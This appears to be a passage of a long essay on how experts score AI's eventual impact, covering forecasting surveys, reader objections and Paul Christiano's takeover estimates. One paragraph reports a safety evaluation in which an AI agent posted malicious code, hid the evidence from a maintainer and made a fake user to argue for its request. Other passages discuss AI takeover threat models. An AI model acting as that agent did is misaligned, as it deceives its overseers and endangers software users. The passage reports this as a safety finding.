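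The reader and Mowshowitz agree more than it seems. The reader accepts that there will be strong pressure to hand decisions to AI, and that things get much riskier if AI improves very fast or alignment is very hard. They disagree about whether people would act while they still had the power to. Voters could elect a politician who campaigned on the dangers of AI, but that would help only if elections still affected what happened.

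### Moral facts, cheap kindness and extinction

Other objections concern the list itself. One reader asked why moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, was in the same class as easy alignment. An optimist might hope that a very intelligent AI would discover these moral facts and act on them. But people who think alignment is easy usually accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and expect engineers to give it a good one.

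A second reader pointed out that moral realism isn't enough for the optimist's hope. Most moral realists think a person can know what is right and not do it. The optimist needs the much rarer view, associated with Plato, that anyone who knows what is right will do it.

If Mowshowitz grouped these arguments by their conclusion, that the AIs themselves will behave well, his ranking tells us very little, because it puts a weak argument from moral philosophy in the same place as a fairly strong one from engineering. Another reader suggested a variant that he leaves out, in which roughly aligned AIs help researchers align the next ones properly. This reader thought many of the leading AI companies were gambling on it.

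The reader who raised moral realism also thought that Mowshowitz had misunderstood the argument that AI might go well because good outcomes for humans would take few resources. As the reader explained it, even a botched attempt at alignment might leave AIs caring about people a little, and that could be enough, because keeping existing humans well would take a tiny fraction of the AIs' resources. Nobody claims that this would save us from an AI that cares only about making paperclips, which would use our atoms to make them. The reader compared AIs that care a little to people who spend a small part of their income on animal welfare, and who wouldn't be satisfied if somebody killed the animals and replaced them with artificial pets. The reader allowed that one might doubt whether AIs would care about us at all, but found it silly to rank this argument below blind faith.

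The reader is right about the ranking. The post offers a partial answer, which is that an AI that uses some of its resources on humans might lose out to one that doesn't. But the handicap would be small if the AI used only a little. An AI that gave up a thousandth of its resources every year would, after a century, still have about 90 per cent as much as an otherwise identical rival. The comparison with animals is more troubling. Plenty of people care about animals a little, and factory farms exist anyway. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison when they describe the future they fear, in which humans live like cattle, fed and housed by a system they can't understand or influence.

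The last complaint was about Mowshowitz treating "extinction is fine" as a difference in values. A reader noted that one of his examples, that humanity does more harm than good, is a value judgement, but another, that AIs will carry on our values, is mostly a prediction and might be false. The reader also doubted that anything much like present-day humans will exist in ten million years even without AI, and wasn't particularly distressed by the thought of successor species.

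This correction is useful because someone who welcomes AI successors based on that prediction might change their mind if the AIs turned out to care about nothing we care about. But Mowshowitz is right that facts alone can't settle it. Even if AIs inherited our values, we would have to decide whether that made up for the deaths of everyone alive. Slow replacement by distant descendants doesn't raise that question, since nobody has to die early.

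### Paul Christiano's odds

The LessWrong reader who disputed the default began by arguing that Mowshowitz couldn't describe the views of thoughtful optimists well enough for them to recognise those views as their own. The reader's first example was Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. The reader thought Christiano gave good outcomes a decent probability.

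Christiano has since become much more alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. That November he told the audience at his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

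Christiano defines a takeover as AIs pursuing their own goals and running the world, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes this definition and reports that Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would be exceptionally high even then. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

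These figures include the chance that no such AI arrives in time, so they aren't odds on how a 10 would go. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of a takeover given superintelligence is roughly the first figure divided by the second. At full speed, that is more than 10 per cent divided by 33 per cent, or over 30 per cent within the year, and some takeovers would come later. Over three years, a coin flip on takeover implies at least even odds of one if superintelligence arrives. So on the fastest path Christiano is at least as pessimistic about a 10 as Silver, and perhaps as pessimistic as Mowshowitz. A coin flip still leaves a decent chance of avoiding a takeover, so the reader's description of him isn't exactly wrong, but these figures offer little reassurance.

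His reasons differ from Mowshowitz's. Christiano worries mainly that alignment will fail, because training rewards an AI for scoring well, not for helping anyone. According to Field, he told the audience about a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. This is a problem for the LessWrong reader's argument, which depends on AIs answering politicians and regulators honestly.

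In Christiano's account, competition comes in earlier, among the companies that build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. Otherwise, if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead. He thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly up to a year. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. That would be much like the banding together the LessWrong reader hoped for, but Christiano admits that few people share his view.

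## How experts and other writers have scored AI since

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public to score AI on Silver's scale. It used the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey it launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the design and first results. Co-author Arvind Narayanan argues elsewhere that AI will spread slowly.

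The panel began with 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

### What LEAP asked

Panelists assign each level from 5 to 10 a probability of describing AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040, and the probabilities must total 100 per cent. Level 5 is technology of the month, 6 of the year, 7 of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium, while level 10 is an "epoch-defining event".

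The institute changed some of Silver's examples. It added the Industrial Revolution to level 9, and its example of a 10 is the rise of humans, with no mention of AI taking control. It also left the internet out of level 8, where Silver puts it, and this may have lowered some scores. Murphy and colleagues report that panelists who gave low scores often saw current AI as a 5 or a 6, essentially "an extension of the Internet". An extension can matter much less than the original, but some of these panelists might have reconsidered if they had seen the internet listed beside electricity.

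The word "net" is also a problem because Silver's scale measures the size of a change, whether good or bad. A panelist who expected AI to do enormous good and equally enormous harm could reasonably have answered 10, or could have subtracted the harm from the good and answered 5.

The institute will never grade the answers because it considers the question "inherently subjective". Instead, it offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. It plans to ask the panel in December 2030 about another subjective question, which of three scenarios for the pace of AI progress came true. It could do something similar for this question. The result wouldn't be an objective score, but it would show whether people agree about AI's level once they have seen what AI did.

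### The scores

The institute asked the question in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the later survey. The table gives the average probabilities, some of them calculated by subtraction.

| Group | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
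| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% (24% for a 9, 11% for a 10) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% (23% for a 9, 8.5% for a 10) |

The outcome the experts consider most likely is therefore close to Mowshowitz's "only internet big", which he expects if progress stalls. In 2025 they gave only a 15 per cent chance that AI would be a 6 or less, so they are also far from agreeing with the people who think AI is mostly hype.

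The most useful comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, because a group's average can rise just because different people answered the second time. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

These shifts are modest, and individual scores moved in both directions. About 15 per cent of the 264 raised their score by more than a full level, but 11 per cent lowered theirs by as much. The clearest change was in the level each person thought most likely. In 2025, 38 per cent of the experts chose level 8, and in 2026, 53 per cent did. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 the first time and level 8 the second.

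### A mean of 8 and an expected impact of 9

On a logarithmic scale with tenfold steps, a move from 9 to 10 adds a thousand times as much impact as a move from 6 to 7, but averaging the levels treats the two moves as equal. An average near electricity's level therefore doesn't mean that the experts expect AI to be about as important as electricity.

To average the impact itself, let a level-8 technology have an impact of 1. A 7 then has an impact of 0.1, a 9 has 10 and a 10 has 100. If all of the experts' remaining 30 per cent in 2026 is at level 7, the expected impact is

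0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

The 11 per cent chance of a 10 accounts for 11 of the 13.8, or about 80 per cent. Moving some of the lowest 30 per cent down to levels 5 and 6 would leave the total almost unchanged. An impact of 13.8 corresponds to a level of 8 + log₁₀ 13.8, or about 9.1. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives an impact of 11.2, or just over level 9.

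The experts' mean level is about 8, but their expected impact is more than ten times that of a typical 8. Nearly all of the difference comes from an outcome they consider unlikely.

The result assumes that each step on the scale is literally a tenfold increase in impact, which Silver's own examples give reason to doubt. If each step only tripled the impact, the expected impact would be about level 8.7, and level 10 outcomes would account for a little under half of it. If each step multiplied the impact by about 32, as with earthquake energy, the expected impact would be level 9.4, and level 10 outcomes would account for 93 per cent of it.

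The 11 per cent is also unreliable. People who divide 100 points among listed options tend to give every option something, even one they don't take seriously. And the typical expert may not give a 10 an 11 per cent chance, since the average would be the same if one expert in nine were certain of a 10 and the others ruled it out. But even a large correction wouldn't change the conclusion. If the true figure were 5 per cent and the other 6 points belonged at level 8, the expected impact would still be at level 8.9.

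### Where the experts differ from Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz can hardly imagine AI stopping at 9, yet the experts give a 9 more than twice the probability of a 10. They differ partly because he scores AI's eventual impact, while the experts score its impact by 2040. AI that scores a 9 in 2040 could still reach 10 later.

The experts' forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) suggest that the date matters a lot, because AGI, if it comes this century, would probably arrive too late to affect their scores. In the 2026 survey the institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they would, the median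 expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying 80 per cent by 25 per cent gives only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

People still disagree about what very capable AI would do. In 2025 the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for the end of 2030. In this scenario AI can do years of research in weeks or months and run a company as well as a very good chief executive, and a robot can walk into any home in the world and fix the plumbing. Mowshowitz would surely expect a 10 soon afterwards, but in 2026 the experts gave only an 11 per cent chance of a 10 by 2040. Together, the two forecasts imply at least a 12 per cent chance that AI reaches the rapid scenario by the end of 2030 but still hasn't had the impact of a 10 by 2040.

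That 12 per cent is a rough estimate, because the figures behind it come from different surveys. They are also hard to reconcile with the AGI forecast, since the rapid scenario gets 23 per cent by 2030 and AGI only 20 per cent by 2039. Still, many experts seem to think that AI could match the best humans without quickly transforming the world.

Panelists who gave low scores mainly cited bottlenecks. One explained that a bottleneck costs more when everything around it speeds up, so a large increase in global shipping would make a blockage in the Suez Canal far more expensive. The panelist suspected that the economy contains thousands of such bottlenecks, perhaps millions, which nobody will notice until AI has sped up the work on either side of them. This is a better argument than most of the 34 on Mowshowitz's list, because it starts from the assumption that AI will be extremely capable. Panelists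 who gave high scores replied that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did, and that AI will start to improve AI. The first reply helps answer the concern about bottlenecks in adoption, but neither does much to answer the concern about a shortage of electricity or chips.

The institute's scores don't show whether a 10 would be good. In a separate question, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. A later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Mowshowitz wanted size and value kept apart, but what matters most for his argument is how well things would go *if* AI reached 10. Answers to a general question about the next 20 years don't show that, because most respondents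 don't expect a 10.

### Silver's later views

In January 2025, Silver separated the same two questions by drawing a grid with one axis for whether AI is important and another for whether it is good. The public is closer than the experts to the grid's "unimportant and bad" corner. He also rated AI a "high 7 or low 8" if progress was weak, a little below the 8.0 to 8.5 that Mowshowitz gives for a similar case.

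For a while Silver seemed to lean towards the slower end. In an August 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted in New Savanna (2025), he said that AI's progress over the past year had been at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. He also stood by his view that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters, while Cowen thought it would need one or two. Cowen's estimate looks much closer, since Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus.

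Early in 2026 Silver was still reluctant to say what he thought about a technological singularity, which would be a 10 on his scale. But by late November, he called it insane that AI companies were "racing toward recursive superintelligence" without a confident plan to control it (Silver, 2026). This suggests that he didn't expect AI to stop at a low 8, though the remark isn't a score, and he could fear the race without being sure that any company would reach superintelligence.

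### Newman's fifty years

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, thinks there is a strong case that people will build what he calls "Richter 10.0 AI" within 50 years, and possibly much sooner, but he doesn't think it is imminent. He usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects.

His case for 50 years, in Second Thoughts, starts with the progress since 1975. The most advanced AI then included rule-based programs for medical diagnosis that never reached real-world use. By 2025 AI could discuss almost any subject and was overtaking elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions. He finds it hard to believe that another 50 years of such progress would fall short of science fiction. This is suggestive, but the trend is in what AI can do, and the panelists who worry about bottlenecks doubt that its impact will keep up.

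Newman answers them with a story set on the asteroid Ceres, where there are no permitting delays and no human jobs to lose. In 2055 a company or a government lands 10,000 robots there, and they build enough equipment to double their number every year. By 2065 there are 10 million. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots and as many digital minds doing research. The arithmetic is right, since ten doublings multiply the robots by about a thousand and twenty more multiply them by about a million.

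The story is a convincing reply to the argument that human institutions would be a bottleneck. It is less convincing about physical bottlenecks, because Newman assumes that robots can make every part of a robot, including the chips, from what they find on an asteroid. One of his readers pointed out that if robots could do that, they might not need human-level intelligence. In that case, reaching a 10 on the scale would depend at least as much on manufacturing as on AI.

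Another reader questioned Newman's argument that AI is different from earlier technologies because it may become more adaptable than people and retrain for new jobs faster than they can. When the reader's father wanted to transcribe some handwritten documents, GPT-4o produced gibberish, and no amount of coaching would have helped. Gemini 3, a later model, did it well enough to be useful. The improvement came from a company building a better model rather than from a model adapting to the task. This distinction matters less if better models keep arriving every few months, but the adaptability Newman describes still depends on the companies that train the models.

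### What has happened since 2024

Mowshowitz said in 2024 that we would learn a lot from the first GPT-5-level models about whether progress was stalling. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* explains the case for a stall. According to that case, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI trained larger models on more text, but the same approach brought diminishing returns after GPT-4.

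Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compares GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead of with the models released just before it. The score on a composite of leading benchmarks rose from 25 to 69 out of 100, while the cost of processing a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) fell from $37.50 to $3.44. That drop is close to the tenfold fall in cost that Mowshowitz expected even if progress stalled, but some of it happened before he wrote, since $37.50 was GPT-4's original price in 2023. The higher benchmark score is harder to reconcile with a stall.

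Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, but he rejected the fastest forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated the true figure at about 40 per cent, and at 20 to 25 per cent for code that people put to use, a gap that is a small example of slow diffusion.

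AI has since advanced well beyond the stall scenario. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and said that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

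The LEAP experts were too cautious about this. In spring 2026 the median expert thought AI would probably need until 2030 to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability. Getting from there to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or about five months if the 80 per cent horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

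AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

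One event can't refute a 10 per cent forecast, and some panelists had chosen low numbers for 2027 because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. Others argued that AI of the current kind could recombine known techniques but couldn't produce the deep new ideas that such problems demand. That argument now looks wrong, and it resembles two of those on Mowshowitz's list.

These misses are a reason to suspect that the panel's scores on Silver's scale are also too low, but they don't prove it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a great achievement, but it will change very few people's daily lives, at least for now. The experts may have underestimated what AI can do and still be right about how slowly society changes. Mowshowitz himself is less sure of the timing than of the eventual outcome. In *AI #195* (2026) he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within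 a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added that they might not.

American economic data do not yet show changes as large as a 9 would bring. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.1 per cent in a year, about the average since the Second World War. Unemployment that month was 4.0 per cent. If AI had already replaced a large share of workers, at least one of these numbers would probably be unusual.

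Growth figures would be a poor early warning, though. LEAP gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of a 9, yet British output per person grew by well under 1 per cent a year in the revolution's first decades. A statistician in 1790 would have seen no sign in such figures that a technology of the millennium had arrived.
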